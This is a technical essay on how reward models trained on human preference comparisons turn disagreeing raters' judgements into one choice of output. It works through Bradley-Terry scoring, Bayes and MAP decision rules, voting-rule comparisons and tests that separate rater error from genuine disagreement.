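# Choosing a single output when human raters disagree: decision rules for preference-trained reward models

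## What a reward model learns and what makes an output optimal

A reward model is a statistical model, trained on human judgements, that gives a numerical score to each response a language model might produce to a prompt. Developers use the scores to pick one response from several candidates, or to train the language model to produce high-scoring responses more often. The second practice is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it usually follows the long first stage of training, in which the language model learns to predict text. Developers turned to human judgements because most people can say which of two answers they prefer, even though nobody can fully describe what a good answer to an open question looks like.

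Raters, the people whose judgements serve as the data, often disagree. Sometimes a rater has made an error, such as misreading a response or clicking the wrong button, but raters can also want different things. If the prompt asks for comments on a poem, one rater may want blunt criticism and another encouragement, and neither is mistaken. The reward model gives each response a single score in both cases. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) survey this problem in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, using social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into one decision. They point out that the usual method treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise in measurements of one shared standard. When raters want different things, fitting a reward model amounts to combining their preferences with a voting rule that nobody deliberately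 chose.

So it is unclear what the top-scoring response is best for. In statistics, the Bayes decision rule defines exactly which choice is best under uncertainty. Its most familiar special case is the maximum a posteriori (MAP) rule, which picks the most probable answer. Whether the highest-reward response can be called "optimal" in this sense depends on the details of both the scores and the decision rule.

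### From comparisons to scores

The raw data are mostly pairwise comparisons. A rater sees a prompt x and two responses, y and y′, and marks the better one. If a rater ranks a longer list, developers often break the ranking into pairs, so four ranked responses yield six comparisons. Each pair has an underlying win rate, which is the share of all raters who prefer y to y′ on that prompt.

To get from win rates to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the chance of preferring one response a function of the difference in score:

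P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Here r(x, y) is the score, or reward, of response y to prompt x, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a win rate of 0.50. A difference of 0.2 gives the higher-scoring response a win rate of about 0.55, a difference of 1 about 0.73, and a difference of 2 about 0.88. Win rates depend only on these differences, so adding the same constant to every response's score on a prompt doesn't change them.

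The formula can be derived from a simple model of how raters choose. Each response has a fixed underlying worth. Each time a rater compares two responses, they perceive each one's worth plus a random disturbance and pick the response that looks better. If the disturbances follow a Gumbel distribution, the probability of picking y is exactly the logistic function of the difference in worth. In this model, the underlying worth is the same for every rater, and all disagreement comes from the disturbances.

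Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded comparisons most probable. For a comparison in which the rater preferred y⁺ to y⁻, the logistic loss is

log(1 + exp(−(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)))),

and training minimises the sum of this quantity over the whole dataset. The loss is about 0.69 when the two scores are equal. It falls to 0.13 when the preferred response is ahead by 2, and rises to 2.13 when it is behind by 2.

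If 55 of 100 raters prefer the first of two responses, and d is the first response's score minus the second's, the total loss is 55·log(1 + e^(−d)) + 45·log(1 + e^(d)). The loss is smallest when σ(d) = 0.55, which gives a d of about 0.20. This fitted gap reproduces the win rate, which is the only information in the comparisons. The gap would be the same whether the 55–45 split came from 100 nearly indifferent raters who each leaned slightly toward the first response, or from 55 who were strongly for it and 45 who were strongly against it.

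In practice, a reward model is a neural network that uses one set of parameters to score all responses to all prompts, so it cannot set each response's score independently. The parameters must be shared because the comparisons cover only a tiny part of what a language model can write. Halpern and colleagues write that the learned preferences must generalise from judged responses to unseen ones, from the prompts in the dataset to other prompts, and from the participating raters to the wider population of users.

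### Three ways to use the scores

The simplest use is to take a fixed list of candidates Y and output the argmax, the candidate at which the score is highest:

ŷ = argmax over y in Y of r(x, y).

Best-of-n sampling applies the same step to candidates that the language model writes itself. The system draws n responses y₁, …, yₙ independently from the base model, the language model as it stood before any use of the reward, and outputs

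ŷ = argmax over i = 1, …, n of r(x, yᵢ).

The third use changes the language model. Researchers call a language model in this role a policy, written π, because it assigns to each prompt a probability distribution over responses. Training looks for the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base),

where the average E runs over prompts and over the policy's own responses. The second term is a penalty for leaving the base model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions coincide and grows as the policy shifts toward responses that the base model would rarely write. If training could reach the exact optimum, the result would be

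π*(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y)),

so that each response keeps its old probability multiplied by a factor that rises with its reward. The number β sets how strongly training pushes toward high reward, and as it grows the policy closes in on the single top-scoring response. (Many papers write β for the weight on the penalty, which is the reciprocal of the β used here.)

All three procedures favour the response with the highest score, and none checks whether that score means anything in particular.

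### The Bayes decision rule and its three familiar cases

The Bayes decision rule needs a list of possible actions, an unknown quantity Y that the decision is meant to get right (the target), probabilities for the values that the target might take, and a loss function L(a, y), which states the cost of taking action a when the target turns out to be y. The rule is to take the action with the lowest expected loss:

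â = argmin over a of E[L(a, Y)].

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) states the rule this way and notes that such an action may not exist or be unique, although it does exist in most practical cases. When the action is a guess at the target itself, three loss functions each give a different well-known answer.

Under 0-1 loss, a wrong guess has a loss of 1 and the right guess has a loss of 0. The expected loss of guessing a is the probability that the target is something else, 1 − P(Y = a). This is smallest when P(Y = a) is largest, so the best guess is the mode, the most probable value. Choosing the mode is called the MAP rule. The argument holds for discrete targets, such as labels or whole-number scores.

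Absolute loss, |a − y|, is the distance between the guess a and the value y, and the median minimizes its expected value. Raising the guess slightly moves it further from every value at or below it and closer to every value above it, so the expected loss falls as long as more than half of the probability lies above the guess.

Squared loss, (a − y)², penalizes large misses heavily. The expected loss is the variance of Y plus (a − mean)². The guess a affects only the second term, which is zero when a equals the mean, so the mean minimizes the expected loss.

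For targets on a continuous scale, the best guess under 0-1 loss does not always approach the mode, contrary to a common textbook claim. The chance of hitting a continuous value exactly is zero, so statisticians count a guess as right if it falls within some small distance of the truth, and then let that distance shrink. Bassett and Deride (2016), in *Maximum a Posteriori Estimators as a Limit of Bayes Estimators*, give a counterexample. Their probability density has its single highest point at zero, on a sharp spike, and further out it has an endless series of ever narrower plateaus whose heights approach that of the spike. For each distance in a shrinking sequence, some plateau holds more probability within that distance than the spike does, so the best guess at those distances is never near zero. They also give a condition on the density that rules such cases out. The problem does not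 arise when choosing from a finite list of labels or responses, so the maximum a posteriori (MAP) choice is Bayes-optimal there, but for continuous scores that claim requires a further condition.

### One set of probabilities, three best answers

Suppose that a system must state in advance what score, on a scale from 1 to 5, the next rater will give to some response. The response is divisive. The probabilities are 0.40 for a score of 1, 0.05 for a 2, 0.20 for a 4 and 0.35 for a 5; nobody gives it a 3. The mode is 1. Adding up from the bottom, the probability reaches 0.45 at a score of 2 and passes one half at 4, so the median is 4. The mean is 0.40 + 0.10 + 0.80 + 1.75 = 3.05. Each answer is the best of the three by its own loss function and beaten under the other two:

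| Answer | Expected 0-1 loss | Expected absolute loss | Expected squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (mode) | 0.60 | 2.05 | 7.45 |
| 4 (median) | 0.80 | 1.65 | 4.15 |
| 3.05 (mean) | 1.00 | 1.75 | 3.25 |

Even though the system has the exact probabilities, it has no best answer until someone chooses a loss. Of the three candidates, the mode corresponds to a terrible response, the median to a good one, and the mean to a mediocre one, a rating that no rater would give.

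The MAP answer also depends on how finely the target divides the possibilities. If the system only had to predict whether the next rater will like the response (a 4 or 5) or dislike it (a 1 or 2), the MAP answer would be "like", with probability 0.55. Yet the most probable single score is 1, the lowest, because nearly all the raters who dislike the response give it a 1, while those who like it divide more evenly between 4 and 5.

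More data makes the differences go away for some targets. One such target is the share of the whole population that prefers one response to another. Suppose 55 out of 100 sampled raters prefer the first, and all shares were assumed equally likely beforehand. The standard updating formula, as set out in *The Bayesian Way* (2025), a review of Bayesian statistics, then yields a posterior distribution (the probabilities after seeing the data) with mode 0.550, mean 0.549 and a median between them. With more raters, the distribution becomes narrower and closer to a symmetrical bell curve, and the choice among the three losses soon stops mattering. More data would not remove the differences in the rating example, because its probabilities describe how raters differ from one another. A larger sample would measure that spread more precisely without reducing it.

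Gneiting uses a simulation to show how misleading a comparison of forecasters can be when nobody specifies the loss in advance. Three forecasters predict a volatile asset price over 100,000 days. A statistician knows the process that generates the price and always reports the true mean, while an optimist always says 5 and a pessimist always says 0.05. The statistician has the lowest average squared error, at 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. By absolute error the pessimist narrowly beats the statistician, 0.96 to 0.97. By relative error, which divides each miss by the forecast, the optimist wins. A fourth forecaster, who has the statistician's knowledge but learns the loss beforehand and reports the matching Bayes answer, does at least as well as the other three on every measure. Gneiting concludes that a request for a "best" forecast has no definite meaning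 unless it specifies either the loss or the feature of the distribution to report, such as the mean or median. That seems right, and the argument also applies outside forecasting.

When the two kinds of error are not equally bad, the best decision can differ from the most probable answer, even if there are only two possible answers. Hardt and Recht (2021), in the machine-learning textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, derive the MAP rule, which picks the most probable answer, by assuming that both kinds of error are equally bad. They also give an example where they are not. A signal is present once in a million cases. A false alarm loses 100, a correct detection gains 1,000,000, and reporting "absent" gains or loses nothing either way. The MAP rule would report a signal only when the observation is about a million times more likely with the signal than without it. The rule with the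 lowest expected loss does so at a ratio of about 100. At that point the chance that the signal is present is still only about one in 10,000, but this is enough because a correct detection gains 10,000 times what a false alarm loses. The MAP rule makes the fewest errors, but it reports "absent" in every case between those two ratios, where reporting a signal would produce a gain on average. The size of the missed gain depends on how clearly the signal stands out from the noise.

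Responses to a prompt do not lie on a number line, so a set of comments on a poem, for example, has no mean or median. We can still apply the general form of the rule by defining a loss for giving response a when the target is y and choosing the response with the lowest expected loss. Choosing the response with the highest reward is a Bayes decision in this sense if ranking responses from highest to lowest reward gives the same order as ranking them from lowest to highest expected loss, for a loss that somebody actually cares about. This differs from the MAP rule, even though both use an argmax, because MAP maximises a probability and a Bradley–Terry reward is not a probability but a number fitted so that differences between rewards account for win rates.

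### Three responses and two groups of raters

For example, suppose someone posts a poem and asks for comments, and there are three candidate responses. Response A is blunt criticism. Response B is warm and makes one useful suggestion. Response C is B with several paragraphs of padding. 55% of the raters want bluntness above all and rank the responses A, B, C. The other 45% dislike harshness and rank them B, C, A. Every rater is careful and consistent, so none of the disagreement is error.

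The win rates follow directly. Each entry is the share of raters who prefer the response on the left to the response at the top:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.45 | – | 1.00 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.00 | – |

No set of Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce this table. A's win rate of 0.55 against both B and C requires its score to be 0.20 higher than each of theirs. B and C would then have equal scores, and the model would predict that raters split evenly between them, but every rater prefers B to C. Training still produces scores, which are a compromise among the three win rates. Their order depends on each response's Borda score, its average win rate against the responses in the comparison data.

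Response A is an obvious candidate because a majority of raters prefers it to B and a majority prefers it to C. That makes it the Condorcet winner, the response that beats each of the others in a head-to-head majority vote, which many people regard as close to the meaning of "what the group prefers". A is also the first choice of more raters than any other response. But 45% of the raters rank A last. Nobody ranks B last, since the majority that ranks A first ranks B second and the minority ranks B first.

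Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, explains that different voting rules can select different winners from identical rankings, and treats the choice of rule as a value judgement. C is ruled out here because every rater prefers B. A is favoured if we count how many raters prefer each response in every pair, and B if we consider how far down the list a response falls for the raters who did not get their favourite. The rankings don't show how much the 55% would mind B or the 45% would mind A, which many people would want to know before deciding. The system has to choose between A and B without that information.

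## Naming the target before applying the MAP rule

The MAP rule selects the most probable value of the target, so we must define the target before using the rule to choose between A and B. We don't need to know how much the raters would mind getting the response they did not want. In the poem example, the target could be a hidden fact about which response is best, the favourite of a randomly drawn rater, the preference of the user who posted the poem, or the welfare of everyone whom the choice affects. The rankings are the same in all four cases, but the MAP answer can differ, and so can the sense in which it is optimal.

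### A hidden true label

The MAP rule is on its firmest ground when the question has a correct answer, such as whether a response contains a factual error. If two raters disagree about that, one of them is wrong. Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, trace the usual statistical treatment to a model that Dawid and Skene proposed in the late 1970s. Every item has one true label, which nobody observes. Every rater has a confusion matrix, a table with the probability of each answer for each possible true label. A rater who often misses errors but rarely invents them has a different table from a rater who does the reverse. The model also assumes that, given the true label, raters answer independently. The MAP estimate of the label is then

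ŷ = argmax over k of [log P(Y = k) + Σₘ log P(rater m answers zₘ | Y = k)],

where zₘ is the answer that rater m gave. The first term reflects how common label k is. The sum adds up the evidence from the raters, and a reliable rater's answer moves it further than an unreliable rater's.

Suppose that half of all responses contain an error, that one rater is right 95% of the time, and that two others are right 60% of the time. The first rater reports an error and the other two report none. The first rater's answer puts the odds of an error at 0.95/0.05, or 19 to 1. Each of the other two answers divides the odds by 1.5, which leaves about 8.4 to 1. The MAP answer is "error", with probability 0.89, even though the majority voted the other way. In practice, developers don't know the raters' reliabilities in advance, so they use algorithms that alternate between estimating the labels from the reliabilities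 and estimating the reliabilities from the labels.

*Blind Multiclass Ensemble Classification* (Traganitis, Pagès-Zamora and Giannakis, 2017) points out that the MAP label minimises the average probability of error if the raters answer independently. Raters who share a misconception break that condition. *Multi-annotator Deep Learning* (Herde, Huseljic and Sick, 2023) gives the example of eight raters who label a photograph of a jaguar. The majority answer is "leopard", because the two animals look alike, and the raters fall into groups that make similar errors. A formula that treats every "leopard" as independent evidence will be too confident in the wrong label.

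Most projects skip the confusion matrices and take a majority vote. Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2026), in *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, work out when this loses nothing compared with a MAP rule that has the true error rates. Their simplest case has two labels and an odd number of raters, who all have the same chance ϱ of giving the wrong label, with ϱ below one half. Majority vote then matches the MAP rule if and only if

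ϱ < ν < 1 − ϱ,

where ν is the share of items whose true label is the first of the two. The reason is easiest to see in the closest possible vote. Opposing votes cancel, one surplus vote remains, and that vote multiplies the odds by (1 − ϱ)/ϱ. If the majority's label is so rare that the prior odds against it exceed this factor, the MAP rule overrides the vote.

In one simulation by Purificato and colleagues, raters err 30% of the time and one label is four times as common as the other. One extra vote for the rare label multiplies its odds by only 2.3, so a two-to-one vote is not enough to overcome the 4-to-1 odds against it. Majority vote recovers 78.6% of the labels and the MAP rule 84.1%. The gap is larger when raters find one label harder to recognise. In another simulation, 90% of items have a label that raters recognise only 60% of the time, while they recognise the rare label 90% of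 the time. Majority vote gets 67.8% right and MAP 91.5%, because the common label is more probable even if only one of three raters votes for it. The two rules tie at 97.1% when the labels are equally common and raters err 10% of the time, and at 94.2% on a real dataset of 500 items with nearly balanced labels, where the researchers estimated the error rates from trusted answers.

When a true label exists, the MAP answer is the best available guess at it, and majority vote is often just as good. Some questions have no true label. Ibrahim and colleagues mention sentiment analysis and artistic evaluation as areas where labels can be fairly subjective, and comments on a poem are surely close to artistic evaluation.

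### Rankings as evidence about the best response

The same reasoning extends from labels to rankings if we assume that the responses have a true order of quality and that raters perceive it imperfectly. The Marquis de Condorcet took this view of voting in the eighteenth century. He saw voting as a way to combine information, and thought that voters who made no errors of judgement would all agree. Young (1995), in *Optimal Voting Rules*, contrasts this with the modern view, in which voting combines diverse preferences and values.

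In Condorcet's model, a rater puts any two responses in the right order with some probability p above one half. Conitzer and Sandholm (2012), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, recount that Condorcet found the maximum likelihood ranking for two and three candidates, and that Young later showed the general solution to be a rule John Kemeny had proposed on other grounds. The rule selects the ranking with the fewest disagreements with the raters, counted pair by pair. With 100 raters in the 55/45 example, the ranking A, B, C conflicts with 90 of their 300 pairwise judgements, since each of the 45 minority raters puts both B and C above A. The ranking B, A, C conflicts with 100 and B, C, A with 110. The other three rankings each conflict with at least 190, because they place C above B and every rater prefers B to C. So A, B, C is the most probable true ranking if all rankings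 were equally probable beforehand.

Whether A is also the response most likely to be the best depends on p. In this model, each additional disagreement multiplies a ranking's probability by (1 − p)/p. If p is 0.60, A has a 98% chance of being the best response. If p is 0.51, the ranking A, B, C is still the most probable, at 46%, but two fairly probable rankings have B at the top, and together they give B a 52% chance of being the best, against 47% for A. The MAP ranking then puts A first, while the MAP best response is B, although both come from the same probabilities.

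Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, found that the majority's choice is not always the most likely to be best, contrary to Condorcet's claim, and that the Borda rule sometimes gives a sharper estimate. Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2014), in *A Statistical Decision-Theoretic Framework for Social Choice*, explain the discrepancy using loss functions. The most likely ranking is the Bayes decision for someone who must name the entire ranking, counts every wrong ranking as equally bad, and starts with a uniform prior. Someone who only has to pick the top response has a different loss function and may need to pick a response other than the one at the top of that ranking. Their proof uses the same pattern as the poem example. Slightly more than half the raters put one response first and another second, and the rest put the majority's second choice first and its favourite last. For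 any p below about 0.59, there are numbers of raters and responses for which the majority's favourite is not the response most likely to be best.

With three responses and 100 raters, the choice switches to B only when p falls below about 0.512. The raters in the example are probably not that unreliable, since only 90 of their 300 judgements conflict with the most probable ranking. Azari Soufiani and colleagues also prove that if raters perceive one true ranking with this kind of noise, both methods settle on the truly best response as the number of raters grows. The choice between the two losses therefore matters little in practice.

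The choice of noise model is a bigger decision. Conitzer and Sandholm work backward from familiar voting rules, asking whether any noise model would make each one a maximum-likelihood estimate, the answer under which the votes are most probable. For every rule that awards points by rank, they construct such a model, in which the probability of a vote is proportional to 2 raised to the number of points it gives the truly best response. The poem example then gives the following results.

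| Points for first, second and third place | A | B | C | Most likely best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 (plurality) | 55 | 45 | 0 | A |
| 2, 1, 0 (Borda) | 110 | 145 | 45 | B |
| 1, 1, 0 (veto) | 55 | 100 | 45 | B |

Each point of difference doubles the odds, so the odds are 2¹⁰ (about a thousand) to one for A over B under the plurality model, and 2³⁵ (about 34 billion) to one for B over A under the Borda model. A developer could report either figure as overwhelming statistical evidence, but could not tell from the rankings alone which noise model to believe.

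Some voting rules are not maximum-likelihood estimates for any noise model with independent votes. If a maximum-likelihood rule picks the same winner from two separate batches of independent votes, it must pick that winner from the combined batch, because the winner made both batches most probable. Conitzer and Sandholm use this to rule out several methods based on pairwise majorities, including Copeland's, which ranks candidates by pairwise victories minus defeats. They also show that, without the assumption of independent votes, every voting rule is a maximum-likelihood estimate for some noise model, such as one that gives zero probability to every set of votes on which the rule would get the answer wrong.

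Knowing the procedure is not enough to infer the target. *Justifications for Generalizations of Approval Voting* (2023) cites a theorem that a voting rule maximises the voters' total utility, for some assignment of utilities, exactly when it is a maximum-likelihood estimate for some noise model. For example, the Borda rule finds the most likely best response under the noise model in the table, and it also finds the response with the highest total utility if every rater gains equally from each step up the ranking. The same calculation can therefore be described as estimating the truth or as serving the group, and neither description is evidence that a truth exists.

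Micha (2025) makes this objection to Bradley–Terry reward models in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, because the models assume a single shared standard, which does not exist when people legitimately disagree. In the poem example, the raters made no errors, so there is no true ranking for their votes to reveal.

### The judgement of a randomly drawn rater

Even without a hidden truth, we can define the target as the favourite response of a rater drawn at random. The probability of each response is then the share of raters who favour it, and the MAP rule returns the plurality favourite. In the poem example this is A, which has probability 0.55. No other fixed guess matches a random rater's favourite more often.

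Weerasooriya, Ororbia and Homan (2021), in *Improving Label Quality by Jointly Modeling Items and Annotators*, distinguish two things a model could learn about a rater: the full distribution of labels and the single most common label. Most projects use the second. They point out that, in practice, disagreement is never all noise or all meaningful.

Li, Ling and colleagues (2020), in *GPM*, a model of rater behaviour, offer a way to sit between the extremes. They treat the truth about an item as a distribution of sincere answers and let each rater sometimes answer carelessly:

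P(rater s gives answer n to item e) = εₛ · θₑₙ + (1 − εₛ) · πₛₙ.

Here θₑₙ is the share of sincere answers equal to n, εₛ is the chance that rater s answers seriously, and πₛ describes what the rater does otherwise, such as always clicking the first option. A rater who sincerely holds a minority view does not count as mistaken. How much of the disagreement in real datasets comes from carelessness is an empirical question, but even with a perfect estimate of the sincere shares, the 55–45 split would remain and someone would still have to choose one response.

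Estimating the most common answer takes few raters when opinion is lopsided. Weerasoriya and colleagues cite earlier work that found three to ten sufficient, but they consider that far too few to estimate the whole distribution. When opinion is closely split, even ten raters are not enough to identify the most common answer. With five raters and a true split of 55 to 45, most of the sample favours the less common answer 41% of the time.

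More raters would fix that, but they would not fix the loss function. Under 0-1 loss, a response has a loss of 0 if it is the rater's favourite and 1 otherwise. A rater who prefers A sees B as a decent second choice and C as the worst of the three, but the loss is 1 for both. For the 45% who prefer B, the loss from A is also 1, even though they rank A last. The MAP rule gives the best prediction of which response a random rater will name as a favourite, which is a different problem from choosing a response that rater will find acceptable.

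### Counting wordings of the same response

The MAP answer also depends on what counts as one response. In the last section's rating example, the most probable answer changed when the scale became coarser. A similar problem is harder to avoid with text, because there are so many ways to write nearly the same thing.

Suppose the candidate list contains two wordings of the blunt criticism, A₁ and A₂. The 55% who want bluntness are now divided, with 30% of all raters slightly preferring A₁ and 25% slightly preferring A₂. The other 45% still prefer B. B becomes the mode through what election theorists call vote splitting, even though 55% of raters would still choose either wording of A over B in a direct comparison.

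In best-of-n sampling, the number of wordings of each kind in the list depends on what the language model tends to generate. If it generates six blunt comments and four warm ones, and each camp divides evenly among its own kind, each blunt comment is the favourite of about 9% of raters and each warm one of about 11%, so a warm comment wins. With four blunt comments and six warm ones, a blunt comment wins, at about 14% against 7.5%. If the list is long enough, every response is the favourite of only a tiny share of raters, and the mode may reflect a small difference in phrasing.

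Grouping the responses before counting solves the problem in this example. If any blunt comment counts as a hit for a rater who wants bluntness, the expected loss is 0.45 for either wording of A and 0.55 for B, so the rule again selects a blunt comment. But someone has to decide which differences matter. One blunt comment might quote the poem's worst line and another might not, and some raters may care more about that than about bluntness. Bayes rules can also give partial credit for similar answers, and researchers have tried such rules on ambiguous tasks. A similarity measure then replaces the grouping, and the rule is no longer MAP.

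### The preference of one user

The third possible target is what the person who posted the poem wants. This is closer to the situation Bayesian methods were designed for, because one person has one actual preference and the system is uncertain about it. If users resemble raters, the share of raters with each preference serves as its prior probability, and anything the user writes can update it.

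Suppose that 70% of people who want bluntness add "be honest" to such a request, while only 30% of those who dislike harshness do. If the user has written "be honest", the probability that he or she wants bluntness rises from 0.55 to

(0.55 × 0.70) / (0.55 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.30) = 0.74.

The MAP choice is A. If the user has not written it, the probability falls to 0.34 and the MAP choice is B. Over many users, this procedure gives more people their favourite response than showing everyone A would.

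That may still not be the best policy. Suppose A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.8 to a user who wants bluntness, while A is worth 0 and B is worth 1 to a user who dislikes harshness. For the user who wrote "be honest", the expected value of A is 0.74 and that of B is 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 1 ≈ 0.85. The Bayes decision under these values is B, although A is much more likely to be the user's favourite. A is the better choice only if the probability that the user wants bluntness exceeds 5/6.

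The probabilities in this calculation are claims about the user, which further evidence could confirm or refute. The values are harder to check because they require comparing, on one scale, what a user who loves bluntness would lose from B with what a sensitive user would lose from A. The system can avoid this comparison by asking the user which kind of comment they want and giving them that one.

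### The welfare of the group

If one response has to serve everyone, the target may be the group's welfare, but then there is no most probable answer for the MAP rule to select until somebody defines welfare. In the poem example, we already know every rater's ranking. If we also knew exactly how much each person values each response, every probability would be 0 or 1. People who agreed on all those facts could still disagree about which response is best for the group, because they could disagree about how to trade one person's gain against another's loss.

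Once someone has defined welfare, the unknown quantity can be people's actual utilities. Choosing the best response for the most probable set of utilities can then fail to maximize expected welfare. Suppose welfare is the sum of utilities over 100 people, and each of the 55 who want bluntness gains 1 from A compared with B. There is a 70% chance that the other 45 find A mildly unpleasant and lose 1 each, and a 30% chance that they find it crushing and lose 3 each. In the more probable case, A is better by 55 − 45 = 10, so this method picks A. In the less probable case, A is worse by 135 − 55 = 80. The expected difference is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 80 = −17, so the Bayes decision is B.

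### Treating the rater as the unknown state

A defender of Bayesian decision theory can accept all of this and reply that MAP was only ever a special case. We could treat the identity of the rater as the unknown state of the world, give rater i a probability wᵢ, write uᵢ(a) for how much that rater values response a, and choose

â = argmax over a of Σᵢ wᵢ · uᵢ(a).

This has the form of a Bayes decision with loss −uᵢ(a). A familiar argument for it in welfare economics is that someone choosing a response, with an equal chance of turning out to be any of the raters, would maximise this sum.

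The reply is mathematically sound and avoids the failures of the MAP rule. In the same set-up, MAP would pick the most probable rater and return that person's favourite response, which produces a 100-way tie when 100 raters have equal weight. Expected utility avoids this tie, and the number of wordings on the list no longer matters in itself, because each response's value depends only on how much people like it.

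But the formula needs the weights and the utilities, which the rankings do not contain. Let g be what each member of the majority gains from A compared with B, and h what each member of the minority loses. A is the better choice if 0.55g is greater than 0.45h, that is, if h is less than about 1.22g. Watching each person choose between gambles would not reveal the scale of their utilities either, because multiplying all of one person's utilities by ten leaves every choice that an expected-utility maximiser makes unchanged, yet can change which response has the highest sum. Some methods estimate the scale from how consistently each rater chooses, but they need further assumptions about what inconsistency means.

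One convention scales each person's utilities from 0 for the worst response to 1 for the best. A then averages 0.55. B averages 0.45 + 0.55b, where b is the value that the majority assigns to B, so B wins whenever b is above 0.18. That seems likely, since B is warm and useful and C is the same text with padding. But the convention assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake, including a rater who barely cares and a user who has spent a year on the poem. That may be fair, but it is a moral choice about how to compare people and can't be derived from a posterior distribution.

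The weights depend partly on facts. If only 40% of the people who post poems want bluntness, compared with 55% of the raters, better data can show this. When g equals h, correcting for the difference switches the choice from A to B. Data cannot determine whether someone who posts fifty poems should count fifty times, whether experienced poets should count for more, or whether people who never use the system but live with its effects should count at all.

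Unlike the probabilities of a hidden label, these weights will not concentrate on one value as data accumulate, because no rater is the true one. If the system shows everyone A, the 55% actually get their favourite and the 45% actually get their last choice.

Azari Soufiani and colleagues judge a decision against the ground truth in a statistical model. They do not count work that judges it by the sum of people's subjective utilities as classical statistical decision theory, as Abraham Wald formulated it. That seems too strict if the question is only whether the formula applies, because it does. But the distinction affects what a developer can claim. When there is a true label, someone who disputes the MAP answer has to dispute the error rates, the prior or how serious each mistake is. If the target is contested, a person can accept every probability and still reject the answer, because they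 would weight people differently or would refuse to offset one person's loss with another's gain.

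## Telling rater error from real disagreement

Developers need to find out why raters disagreed before they can tell whether a contested pair of responses has a true label. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) sorts disagreement into noise, which comes from inattention, unclear guidelines and administrative mistakes, and signal, which arises when raters have to draw on their own beliefs and experience. That division is too coarse for choosing a target. It counts unclear guidelines as noise, although two raters who read a vague instruction differently may both have judged carefully. It also groups taste with values under signal. A developer can often satisfy different tastes by giving people different responses, but that does little to settle whether a system should help with something that might hurt a third party.

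Raters may disagree because someone made an error, because the prompt or instructions can be read in several ways, or because their tastes or values differ. A rater may also have no preference and answer only because the form requires it. No single test identifies the cause, but combining several fairly inexpensive ones can narrow it down.

### Several raters per pair

Several people have to judge the same pair, because a single judgement can't reveal a disagreement. Including some pairs with an obvious answer helps to check whether raters are paying attention. In the poem example, all 100 raters prefer B to C, so they were evidently paying attention, and carelessness is a poor explanation for the 45 who prefer B to A. If the raters shared one preference and slipped 5% of the time, we would expect a split near 95 to 5.

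Adding raters makes the estimate of the split more precise, but it can't show how much people care. Disagreement can also persist as ratings accumulate. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) recounts that Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found this among raters who judged whether one sentence follows from another, and that noise alone could not explain the disagreement.

Researchers usually report agreement as Cohen's κ or Krippendorff's α. Both are 1 when raters always agree and about 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a κ of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, two datasets of human judgements of language-model responses. *Omni-Reward* (2025) reports a higher α of 0.701, but its raters were a small group of PhD students, and it had already dropped 23% of its samples because the criteria for judging them were too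 vague or too specific. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 online participants matched the existing labels in HH-RLHF, a preference dataset from the AI company Anthropic, 56.1% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the dataset's own figure for agreement between researchers and raters is 63%.

Discussion is a useful test for error, since a rater who has overlooked something will often change their answer once a colleague points it out. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) recounts that researchers in an earlier summarisation project agreed with one another about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs of summaries and 80% on the easiest. After they discussed the comparisons, agreement rose to about 95%. Some of that rise may have come from people deferring to a confident colleague.

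Gooding and Mansoor then trained four reward models on 2,000 comparisons each. The model trained on a range of agreement levels predicted held-out choices best, ahead of the one trained on the comparisons with the most agreement. The model trained on those with the least agreement did worst. Gooding and Mansoor think low agreement largely reflects a small difference in quality, as with two similar summaries of a question about a road trip, which split 22 raters evenly. That explanation is plausible for summaries but fits the poem less well, because A and B are very different and the raters may care a great deal which one they get.

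### The same rater twice

Asking raters the same question again distinguishes firm disagreement from indifference. Suppose 55 of 100 raters choose A over B. If 55 firmly prefer A and 45 firmly prefer B, nearly everyone will repeat their answer. If instead every rater picks A with probability 0.55 each time, only about 50% (0.55² + 0.45²) will give the same answer twice.

If 100 raters split 55 to 45, a repeat rate of 75% could mean that half of them have firm preferences and half are guessing. The guessers would add about 25 votes to each side, so the other 50 raters must have split 30 to 20. The majority among raters with a preference would then be 60%.

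Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should run checks of this kind before they combine anyone's judgements. For a set X of items that rater a has scored under two conditions, c₁ and c₂, the rater's consistency is

(1/|X|) · Σ over x in X of 1[ |rₐ(x, c₁) − rₐ(x, c₂)| ≤ τ ],

where rₐ is the score and 1[·] equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The tolerance τ might be 15 points on a 100-point scale. If the rater only chooses between two responses, the answers have to match exactly, and someone who guesses will score about 0.5.

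The two conditions can differ in time, wording or the order of the responses. Ghafouri and colleagues treat instability over time as a sign that the rater has no attitude to measure, and sensitivity to wording as a sign of a constructed preference, which a rater forms on the spot from whatever stands out. Order effects suggest that the rater is saving effort. A fourth check correlates a rater's scores on different items that involve the same value. A low correlation suggests that the rater has either no position or an unsettled one.

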